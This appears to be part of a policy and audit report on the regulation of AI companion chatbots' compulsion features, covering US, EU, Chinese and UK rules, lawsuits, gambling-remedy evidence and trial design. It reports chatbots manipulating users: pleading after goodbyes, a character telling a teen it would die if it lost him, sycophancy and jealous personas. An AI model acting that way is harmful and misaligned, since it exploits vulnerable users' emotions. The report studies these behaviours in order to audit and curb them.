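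The charge of copying is partly fair, since break reminders and age checks came from earlier debates about games and social media. But Oregon's rule on goodbyes addresses something a social media feed can't do, and it has experimental support. Lawmakers would have a stronger answer to Ambrose if they required companies to measure whether the other rules reduce unwanted use.

### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a chatbot law. In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked it to investigate Replika, alleging deceptive advertising and a design that fosters emotional dependence. That June, consumer groups complained to the FTC about characters that posed as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platform. Such complaints don't oblige the FTC to open a case.

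In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm to children. The FTC is gathering evidence for a study, and receiving an order doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The questions are a useful model for an auditor's own requests.

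The FTC accused Cognosphere, the company behind the video game *Genshin Impact*, of breaking children's privacy law and treating players unfairly and deceptively over its loot boxes, which are paid random rewards. In one scenario that the law firm Reed Smith describes, a player might have to open up to 90 more boxes to get a featured hero. Cognosphere agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million. A company that sells random cards in a companion app should therefore check its odds and pricing against this case, whatever state it operates in.

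Several bills in Congress would create national rules. The House's *Conversational AI Services Act* includes the same ban on unpredictable rewards for minors that Idaho and Nebraska have. The CHATBOT Act, which two senators introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions and require age checks for everyone, according to Privacy Security Academy's *Ai Chatbots and the Future of Online Safety* (2025). Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

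### Suing over a product's design

In a design-defect claim, a person argues that a company's design made its product unreasonably dangerous. Many courts also ask whether a safer design was practical. The person then has to show that the defect caused the injury. An experiment that switches off a feature can help with the last two points, since it can show that the product works without the feature and measure the difference the feature makes.

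The social media trials of 2026 tested this approach. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said that features of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. It awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about misleading the public and endangering children. Only the Los Angeles case centred on addictive design. Its verdict concerned one user, so it doesn't establish that the same features harm others, and appeals can change either result.

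Internet companies often defend against lawsuits over compulsive features by citing Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. People who sue social media companies therefore focus on features such as endless scroll rather than users' posts. A chatbot company has a weaker defence because its own model writes the replies, although user-created characters complicate this.

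The other main defence is free speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the company drew him in with addictive design features, according to the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243. In one exchange from the case, a chatbot character told him it would die if it lost him. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The judge allowed claims about the app's design but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

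Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. No jury decided whether the design had caused the harm, and no appeals court ruled on the free-speech defence.

An auditor should describe findings with that distinction between design and ideas in mind. A streak, a notification timer or a missing clock is plainly a design choice. A sentence that pleads with the user looks more like speech, so the auditor should also record the instructions or reward signals behind it. Free-speech challenges are more likely to succeed against New York's limits on opinions and flattery than against Idaho's ban on random points.

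More cases are under way. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it violated consumer protection laws because ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. States that sue under such laws don't always have to prove that an individual was injured, so they can challenge a company's misleading claims about safety or time spent more easily than they can challenge addiction.

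### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it harder to determine who is responsible for an earlier design. The company announced the winning bids on 2 December 2026 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would get the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds.

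The sale still needs a bankruptcy court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. The company denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer, but the platform's new owner would receive adults' accounts and chat histories, though not minors' accounts.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract for bidders, though the court could still add protections to its order.

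Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits against a company, and a court can let a buyer take over a product free of many earlier claims. People with unsettled claims against Character.AI may therefore have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside other creditors. The buyer will still have to obey current chatbot laws. An auditor should ask the buyer which of the old company's safety commitments it has accepted in writing, and whether it has kept the training records and experiment results needed to check the product's design.

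## Checking a product against the rules in Europe and China

The EU has no law specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) explained in a briefing for members of the European Parliament. Its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data may cover them. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would deal with compulsion features much more directly, but neither is law yet. An audit report should therefore list breaches of current law separately from features that the proposals would restrict. China already has binding rules on human-like AI.

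### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the ban without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because it covers techniques that have that effect as well as those designed to have it.

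The harm condition is hard to meet. The "one more thing" message in the farewell study kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds on average, which is hardly significant harm. A character that persuades a suicidal user to keep chatting instead of calling for help would be a much stronger case.

The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. A companion app that gave children coins in the same way could fall under the ban. The Act does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, so an adult's isolation may not count.

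Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even so, *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble".

### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest, among other measures, turning off features by default if they can contribute to excessive use. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

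In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the video recommendation system. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the finding.

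A preliminary finding lets a company see the evidence and respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen later cited the case when calling for stricter rules for children. In late September, Galissaire still described the finding as preliminary, so an auditor should not cite it as a ruling that TikTok broke the law.

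The TikTok case is a useful guide to what regulators look for, but it may not apply to most chatbots. The DSA's rules for online platforms cover services that publish users' content, whereas a chatbot mostly returns its own replies to one person. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* places such products in a regulatory grey area. An app where users publish characters for others to chat with is more likely to count as a platform. An auditor should ask which parts of the product the company treats as covered, and why.

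### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. The case began in February 2023, when the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children.

The fine was for breaching the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). At the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. It also had no way to check users' ages, though it said minors could not use Replika. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

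The authority did not find that Replika was addictive or that its characters manipulated anyone, so the fine is not evidence of a compulsion feature. But data protection law is useful to an auditor because it doesn't require proof of harm. A companion app needs a legal basis for storing what users confide in it, whatever effect that has on them. The GDPR also gives users the right to get a copy of their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted, and an auditor can use a test account to check whether the app honors both rights.

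### The KIDS Act proposal

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Much of the publicity concerned social media, because the *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own. Article 14 would regulate how companies design AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use, but the proposal would set no similar minimum age for chatbots.

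Roeingh describes the main duties. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. Companies would have to assess risks before launch, and all but small firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

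According to Galissaire, these duties would apply to every user unless the company had confirmed through an age check that the person was over 18. An adult who refused the check would lose persistent memory, as children would.

Article 9 contains the proposal's most detailed list of compulsion features: autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and pressure to return regularly or lose benefits. But it applies to social media and video-sharing platforms, so the seven-day streak in the invented Juniper app, a chatbot, would probably fall outside it. A regulator would have to argue under Article 14 that the streak helps create emotional dependence, which is harder if users only want the coins.

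A survey of French children gives some idea of how many this might concern. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents estimated 26%. Of the users that age, 14% confided in it. The survey covered 970 children aged 11 to 17, so if the ages were evenly represented, that 14% is fewer than 40 children. Confiding in a chatbot also isn't by itself a sign of dependence.

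### Attachment, dependence and training

The proposed EU Kids Act is narrower than Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's statement that chatbots would no longer be able to act as minors' "human friends", reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. As Roeingh points out, the proposal allows companionship and emotional engagement and bans only designs likely to turn them into dependence, and the boundary is unclear. A chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and invite them to come back. Each message seems harmless, but months of them could lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

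Companies would have to predict this effect before launch, and an afternoon of testing can't measure it. An auditor can still check whether the chatbot does what Roeingh places in the grey area: acting upset when the child leaves, claiming to be irreplaceable, and drawing the child away from other people. The scripts for goodbyes and jealousy already cover most of these behaviours, and adult testers can run them while posing as minors. The results would show whether the risky behaviour is present, but showing that dependence is likely would require following users for weeks or months, with much stricter safeguards if they are children.

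The safety exception in the memory rule would let a chatbot recall warning signs such as suicidal thoughts, but a company could abuse it by storing everything in case it proves relevant. An auditor can mention a favourite song and thoughts of self-harm from the same test account, then start a new chat the next day. Under the proposal, the chatbot could use what it was told about self-harm to keep the child safe, but it should not use the favourite song by default.

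Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address model training. This omission may matter less than it seems because the article covers "system behaviors" as well as design features. If a chatbot pleads with children, the company would be responsible whether the pleading came from an instruction or a reward signal. But a regulator that looked only at behaviour would find the problem after training had caused it. Requiring companies to list their reward signals in the risk assessment before launch would help to address this.

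National authorities and the EU's AI Office would enforce the chatbot rules through the AI Act's supervisory system, while the DSA's system would cover social media. A companion chatbot built into a social network could therefore fall under two sets of regulators.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would protect adults as well as children. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Each member state had to turn that directive into national law, whereas the DFA would be a regulation and apply directly. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the KIDS Act and the DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. It means features that lead to compulsive or excessive use.

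According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. The AI category probably includes companions that simulate a relationship to keep people chatting. Companies could still offer most of these features but would have to let users turn them off. The Commission could later update the rules itself through delegated acts.

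The draft also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law protects people from practices that distort such decisions. A company that manipulated someone into another hour of free chat could therefore break the law even if the person bought nothing.

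Several other provisions bear on companion apps:

- A general ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces would apply to any business with an online interface.
- A blacklist of ten dark patterns would include fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.
- Companies could not sell loot boxes to minors, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports.
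- Companies would have to show what items priced in a paid virtual currency cost in real money. For minors, the currency would be off unless a parent approved it.

Linky's card draws would be an obvious target of these rules if the app let minors buy them with paid currency. A pop-up that asks three times whether the user really wants to cancel fits the description of a "repeated attempt" to reverse a decision well. Whether a character's plea to stay also fits is less clear, because a sentence in a conversation may not count as part of the interface. The EU's legislators should settle this before they adopt the text.

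The Commission could investigate some infringements that affect many EU countries and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For the cross-border cases that member states handle, they would have to set the maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had a turnover of €200 million worldwide, including €30 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €12 million, while a national maximum could be as low as €1.2 million.

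Companies would have to comply with the DFA 12 months after it enters into force. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes this as a short time to redesign so many interfaces. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on the DFA.

### The evidence for "addictive design"

In a statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, called addictive design "made-up" and argued that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction. He pointed out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and accused the Commission of confusing addiction with attention and engagement. He also asked whether books and television are addictive too, if a feature is addictive because it leads to "excessive" use.

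This is partly right, since chatbot addiction has no diagnosis either and the effect of unpredictable replies is untested. "Excessive" is also a poor legal standard unless someone specifies how much is too much and who decides. Few people would want a regulator to intervene when an engaging novel keeps a reader up until two in the morning.

A consumer law can be based on whether a company gets people to do something they would not otherwise choose, which doesn't require a diagnosis. Experiments like the farewell study can help show whether this is happening. "Compulsive" use is therefore easier to defend as a legal standard than "excessive" use, provided the law ties it to people's intentions or to harm. The Commission still needs evidence for each feature, since a finding about farewells isn't evidence about streaks.

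The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the DFA could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time. That figure covers all the measures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rules on addictive design. Any estimate of lost time also depends on how much of that time people regret spending.

### Who has to find the off switch

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), makes the opposite complaint, that the DFA would leave people to protect themselves from features that companies design, test and profit from. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing cookies so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models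 and consumers' experience.

She cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off until the user turned them on. This figure leaves out everyone who opposed EU action. If 70% of respondents had supported it, for example, the 58% would be 41% of all respondents (0.58 × 0.70). People who answer EU consultations are also not a random sample.

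Evidence from gambling supports her worry better than the consultation does, since few players used the on-screen clocks that helped them keep to their limits. However, a ban would take streaks away from people who enjoy them and have no trouble stopping. Commissioner Michael McGrath presented the proposal as offering "more choice and control for consumers", in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Turning features off by default would give users the same choice while protecting people who never open the settings.

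Article 29 of the draft would guard against useless off switches by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A switch buried five menus deep would probably breach it. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature with an off switch could still be illegal under the general ban on manipulation. She wants the text to make clear that providing a switch is no defence for a company that has tricked someone into staying.

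An off switch may not stop a chatbot from doing something it learned in training. An auditor can test this by sending 100 goodbyes with the feature on and 100 with it off. If the character pleads with the user to stay 40 times in the first set and 36 in the second, chance could easily explain the difference, so there is no good evidence that the switch does anything. If it pleads only 3 times in the second set, the switch works. The auditor should also check whether the setting stays in place after an app update, a change of character or a change of device.

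The two sides also read the DFA's rule on vulnerable consumers differently. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that tiredness, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. But the draft requires a circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which might cover someone chatting with an AI companion after a bereavement but not someone who is merely lonely one evening.

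### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. It adopted the final measures with other agencies in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The provisions described here are from the draft, which the agencies revised before adoption, so an auditor should confirm each one in the final Chinese text.

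The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It prohibited companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Companies also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Both rules covered adults as well as minors, unlike most of the American limits on features.

An auditor can test the reminder by chatting for slightly more than two hours. A second test should include a five-minute pause just before the two hours are up. If the pause resets the timer, a user who takes short breaks could chat all evening without seeing the reminder.

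The draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. This is more ambitious than anything in the EU proposals, but hours of use are a poor measure of dependence and researchers don't agree on a better one. Assessing emotions also means analysing some of the most private things people tell a chatbot. A more accurate assessment would be more useful to a company that wanted to exploit dependent users, so an auditor should check who can see the results and whether any of them are used to train models.

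The draft was unusually direct about leaving. It required emotional companions to offer a convenient way out and to stop promptly when the user asked to leave, either by pressing a button or by typing. The scripted goodbyes from the farewell study can be used to test almost exactly this requirement. A companion that replied "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably fail.

### The United Kingdom

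British plans focus on sexual content. According to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, the government intends to require age checks for chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play, and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots. The law firm CMS explains that teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to turn on sexually explicit features.

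Critics told the government that its plans could miss companion apps that foster emotional dependence without being mainly sexual or romantic. The minister Liz Kendall indicated that wider measures on chatbots were still to come. The plans could eventually cover simulated affection, depending on how the government defines "intimate", but auditors can't test products against that term until it is defined. Much as with the DSA, it is unclear how far the UK's Online Safety Act covers standalone chatbots.

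### Six features under four sets of rules

The table leaves out the UK because its announced plans do not directly address most of these features. In a serious case, a general law, such as the AI Act's ban on manipulation, could still apply to a feature marked "No express rule".

| Feature | American states | EU law in force | EU proposals | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards | Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon restrict them for minors from 2027 | No express rule | No loot boxes for minors | No addiction as a design goal |
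| Time reminders | Every one to three hours in several states, though some mention only that the chatbot is AI | No express rule | Breaks in social media and video feeds for minors | After two hours of continuous use |
| Memory | New York limits personal details for minors from 2027 | Rights to a copy and, often, deletion | No reuse of minors' past chats by default, except for safety | Users can delete their chats |
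| Proactive messages | New York's limits on emotional appeals to minors may apply | Large platforms must assess the risks | No fake notifications | No express rule |
| Simulated affection | New York restricts it for minors from 2027 | No express rule | No simulated relationships likely to make minors dependent; an off switch for certain AI interactions | No dependence as a design goal |
| Exit | Oregon bans guilt and pleas for sympathy with minors from 2027 | No express rule on goodbyes | No repeated attempts to reverse a decision | Stop promptly when the user asks to leave |

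For a company that sells one product everywhere, adopting the strictest rule in the row on goodbyes would be sensible, since users lose nothing from a plain farewell. Doing the same for memory would be a mistake, because it would take a useful feature away from adults who want it. For rewards, the company would have to choose between rules that restrict different things. A ban on loot boxes covers random items that people pay for, while Idaho's clause covers points given at unpredictable intervals, even if they are free.

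## Choosing remedies and checking that they work

Britain has already changed many of the slot machine features that chatbots may share. According to figures from its regulator, the Gambling Commission, individual sessions then became less intense, but players did not get significantly better at stopping when they meant to. An auditor who recommends a remedy should therefore also say how the company will check whether it reduces compulsive use.

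### What Britain changed

In October 2021, the Gambling Commission limited the speed of online slots, banned automatic play and required operators to show players how long they had played and how much they had won or lost. Its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* contain the current rules, several of which now also cover other casino games. The table pairs the rules with possible chatbot measures.

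| British rule for online slots | Nearest chatbot measure |
|---|---|
| At least 2.5 seconds between the start of one game and the next | A short delay before another regenerated reply |
| A separate press for every game | A voice mode that stops listening until the user taps |
| No celebration of a return that is no larger than the stake | No praise for a session that achieved nothing |
| No encouragement to continue after a player shows a wish to stop | A plain reply to a goodbye |
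| Time played and net loss on display | A session clock and a running total of spending |

The rule on players who want to stop gives the example of offering a free game to someone who has chosen to exit. An AI companion that answers a user's goodbye with "one more thing" does much the same.

Limits on online slot stakes came later. The maximum has been £5 a spin since April 2025, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since May 2025. The UK government had already decided to cut the maximum stake on one type of betting-shop machine from £100 to £2.

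New machines in casinos, arcades and betting shops will also have to make players set limits before they start. According to *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* (Evans, 2026), players will choose a limit of up to 60 minutes and £450 in losses, or accept a default of no more than 20 minutes and £150. The rules start to apply in March 2027. Under the original proposal, described in Vixio's *UK Commission Wants Mandatory Machine Deposit, Time Limits*, players who reached a limit could still continue after a 30-second break, while the machine alerted staff.

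### What players did next

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared the six months before the 2021 rules with the six months after, using data from a sample of operators. The share of sessions that lasted over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. But the total number of sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month, so the number lasting over an hour rose by about 6%. The share of accounts that lost more than £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%.

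Players did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower games, and the Gambling Commission found no sign that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less. It also found no significant change in people's ability to stick to the time they intended to play, the result that matters most for compulsive use. It could not assess the effect on problem gambling.

The effects may be this small for several reasons. The Gambling Commission points out that many people already played more slowly than the new limit. Players can also open a second game in another browser tab. The evaluation had no comparison group and mostly measured a summer against a winter.

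Early figures on the online stake limits look similar. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares the first three months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the limits took effect.

| Online slots | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| Operators' income per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |

Over the same year, the number of sessions rose by 18%, active accounts by 6% and operators' total income from slots by 12%. The average account therefore had about 11% more sessions (1.18 ÷ 1.06) and brought in about 6% more income (1.12 ÷ 1.06). Some operators had changed how they measure sessions, which may explain part of the rise in sessions but not the rise in income per account. These figures can't show what would have happened without the limits. An independent evaluation is due by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*).

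An auditor who looked only at individual sessions would have judged both changes successful, so the effect of a chatbot remedy should be measured per person, over weeks.

### Pop-ups, limits, breaks and self-exclusion

Pop-up messages interrupt play to show people how long they have played, correct a false belief or suggest a break. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined 18 studies and found a moderate short-term effect on behaviour, of about half a standard deviation. The plausible range was wide, from a quarter to three quarters of a standard deviation, and results varied between studies more than chance would explain.

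Pop-up messages on a real gambling site rarely got players to stop. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a site that interrupted players after 1,000 consecutive slots games, or roughly an hour. A simple message immediately ended 75 of 11,232 such sessions (0.67%). A longer one, which added that few people play so much and that the chance of winning does not grow with time, ended 169 of 11,878 (1.42%, though the paper's summary gives 1.39%). Of the 139 players who stopped at least once after the longer message, 98 ignored it in another session.

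The site showed the two messages in different months rather than assigning them at random, and Auer worked for a company that sells such tools. But sessions ended far more often at exactly 1,000 games than just before or after, so the pop-up almost certainly caused those exits.

The timing of a warning also matters. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, found mixed evidence on general pop-ups. In one study it describes, people who saw warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but warnings during a losing run did not reduce play. A chatbot user who is stuck on a broken script may be similarly hard to interrupt.

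Limits that people set in advance have better support. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* describes small laboratory studies in which a reminder helped gamblers keep to a spending limit. The evidence from phones is stronger. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave a random group of Americans an app for limiting their own future use of social media and similar apps. Their use of these apps fell by about 16%, although nobody paid them to set a limit. Because people chose the limits themselves, the result is also evidence about their intentions.

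Forced breaks can backfire. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues (2016) interrupted students playing simulated blackjack and found that an eight-minute break with no message left them craving the game more than no break did. A break with no message could have the same effect in a chat, particularly in the middle of a story.

Self-exclusion lets gamblers bar themselves from casinos for months or years. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2007) followed 161 people who had done this in Quebec and found weaker urges to gamble and fewer problems over the next two years. But people tend to sign up when things are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. The chatbot equivalent is a lock that the user can't undo on impulse. It should also stop the company from sending messages that invite the user back.

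### What chatbot companies offer

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. Joshi and colleagues criticise the design in OpenAI's announcement, where "keep chatting" was a large black button and the alternative was small, borderless text that read "This was helpful". Someone who wanted to leave might not realise that they had to click that text. The gambling site had a button labelled "Close game" that closed the game. OpenAI's announcement didn't include how many people took a break, and the design may have changed since, so an auditor should test the current version and ask OpenAI for the results.

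Joshi and colleagues also recommend summaries of use and tools for managing time. Character.AI introduced one such summary in 2025, a weekly email that told parents how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. There is little reason to expect much from information alone, since on-screen clocks did not shorten sessions in gambling research. A summary is more promising if the user can set a limit directly from it.

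ChatGPT's parental controls, launched in September 2025, let parents set quiet hours and turn off memory or voice mode once they have linked their account with their teenager's. The controls don't help teenagers whose parents never link accounts, or teenagers who open a second account. The auditor should check what share of teenagers' accounts have quiet hours switched on, and whether quiet hours reduce those teenagers' late-night use or just move it to another app.

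Adults can switch off ChatGPT's memory and choose its personality. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that tone settings could affect attachment, because chatbots that sought a relationship increased it. Tone settings are less likely to solve sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that a less warm style did not reduce sycophancy's effect on people's judgement. The auditor needs to know how many people change the default for each setting.

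Character.AI went furthest by ending open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day and then lowering the limit over several weeks. The ban applies to every minor the company identifies, including those who would dismiss a reminder. To judge whether the ban helped them, researchers would need to know how many moved to another companion app or claimed to be adults, and how the rest slept and felt afterwards.

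### A first remedy for each finding

A company should remove a feature that does little for users. If many users value the feature, the company should turn it off by default or let them set a limit. A reminder is the weakest remedy because it is easy to dismiss, although several American states require one.

| What the audit found | First remedy | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coins or cards at random | A fixed reward or a listed price | Some people enjoy the surprise, and a predictable streak also brings people back |
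| Repeated regeneration with little improvement | Ask what was wrong before trying again | It slows down people with a good reason to retry |
| Closing teasers | Put the missing fact in the first answer | Answers become longer |
| Praise for unproductive sessions | State what is finished and what is not | Beginners may lose heart |
| No time cues | A visible clock and an optional limit | Most people may ignore both |
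| Pleading after a goodbye | A plain farewell | Some role-play users want a dramatic exit |
| Messages to absent users | Off unless the user turns them on | People may miss messages they would have liked |
| Memory that makes leaving costly | An export that other chatbots can read | It can't copy a character's manner, and a file of secrets can leak |
| A jealous or needy persona | Remove the jealousy and need but keep the warmth | Attached users may feel they have lost someone |
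| Heavy spending on messages or gifts | A monthly spending limit | The user can open a second account |
| Sycophancy | Correct the training signal and retest | Training may exploit errors in the correction |

Plain farewells and quieter notifications are good remedies to start with. Users lose little from either, and both have support from randomised experiments. The farewell study supports plain farewells, and the Australian trial of opting out of gambling marketing supports quieter notifications. The case for changing random rewards in a chatbot relies more on theory.

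Joshi and colleagues propose making role-play and simulated emotion opt-in. This is sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may not want either. On a companion app, nearly everyone would opt in at sign-up, so the choice would change little unless the app also let people adjust particular behaviours, such as jealousy.

### Changing a character that people are attached to

Some users grieve when a company changes a character. De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika's 2023 removal of erotic role-play and found that users who felt their companion was no longer the same tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some were indifferent, but others described grief like that after a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another app. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced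 GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users objected that OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days.

None of this shows how common severe distress is, or whether gradual changes cause less of it than sudden ones. Still, warning people takes little effort. A company can try the new version on new customers first, announce the change several weeks ahead, explain exactly what will differ, and let users save their chats. It should also watch for signs of crisis and have trained staff ready to help.

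A slow transition also harms users, because the behaviour continues in the meantime. If a character threatens suicide when a user tries to leave, the company should stop that behaviour the same day, but removing a relationship level or an affectionate nickname can wait a month.

### Testing a break reminder

Suppose a company wants to know whether a reminder after an hour of chat shortens sessions by 5%. The first time a user reaches an hour, the software randomly assigns them either to see reminders from then on or never to see them. It records each user's average session length over the next four weeks. Assigning users rather than sessions matters because a reminder on Monday could affect what someone does on Tuesday.

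Assume that these users' sessions average 40 minutes and that the standard deviation between users is also 40 minutes. Both figures are assumptions, which the company should replace with its own records. A 5% fall is two minutes. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² ÷ 2² ≈ 6,300 users

If the standard deviation were 80 minutes, each group would need four times as many users. Adjusting for users' pre-trial averages can reduce the number. If those averages have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, the adjustment cuts the requirement by about half, to 3,200 per group (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

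The company should leave people who never reach an hour out of the trial. If only a tenth of participants could ever see the reminder, a two-minute fall among them would average only 0.2 minutes across the whole trial. Detecting that would take about 100 times as many people, given the same standard deviation.

Shorter sessions are no use if people simply come back later, as the invented results below show.

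| Average user | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 40 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Sessions per week | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Total time per week | 200 minutes | 201 minutes |

Here the reminder shortened sessions by exactly 5% but did not reduce total weekly time. The company should choose total weekly time as a main outcome before the trial starts and base the sample size on it. If users did not come back for more, 5% shorter sessions would reduce weekly use by 10 minutes. Assuming a standard deviation of 250 minutes, detecting that change takes about 9,800 users per group (2 × 2.8² × 250² ÷ 10²), compared with 6,300 for session length.

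The time of day matters as well. Someone who stops at one in the morning and returns the next afternoon may have gained an hour's sleep, even if their total chat time for the week is the same. The software should record how soon people return and how much they chat after midnight. It can't record what they do on other apps, so the company could ask some volunteers in each group to share their phones' screen-time reports.

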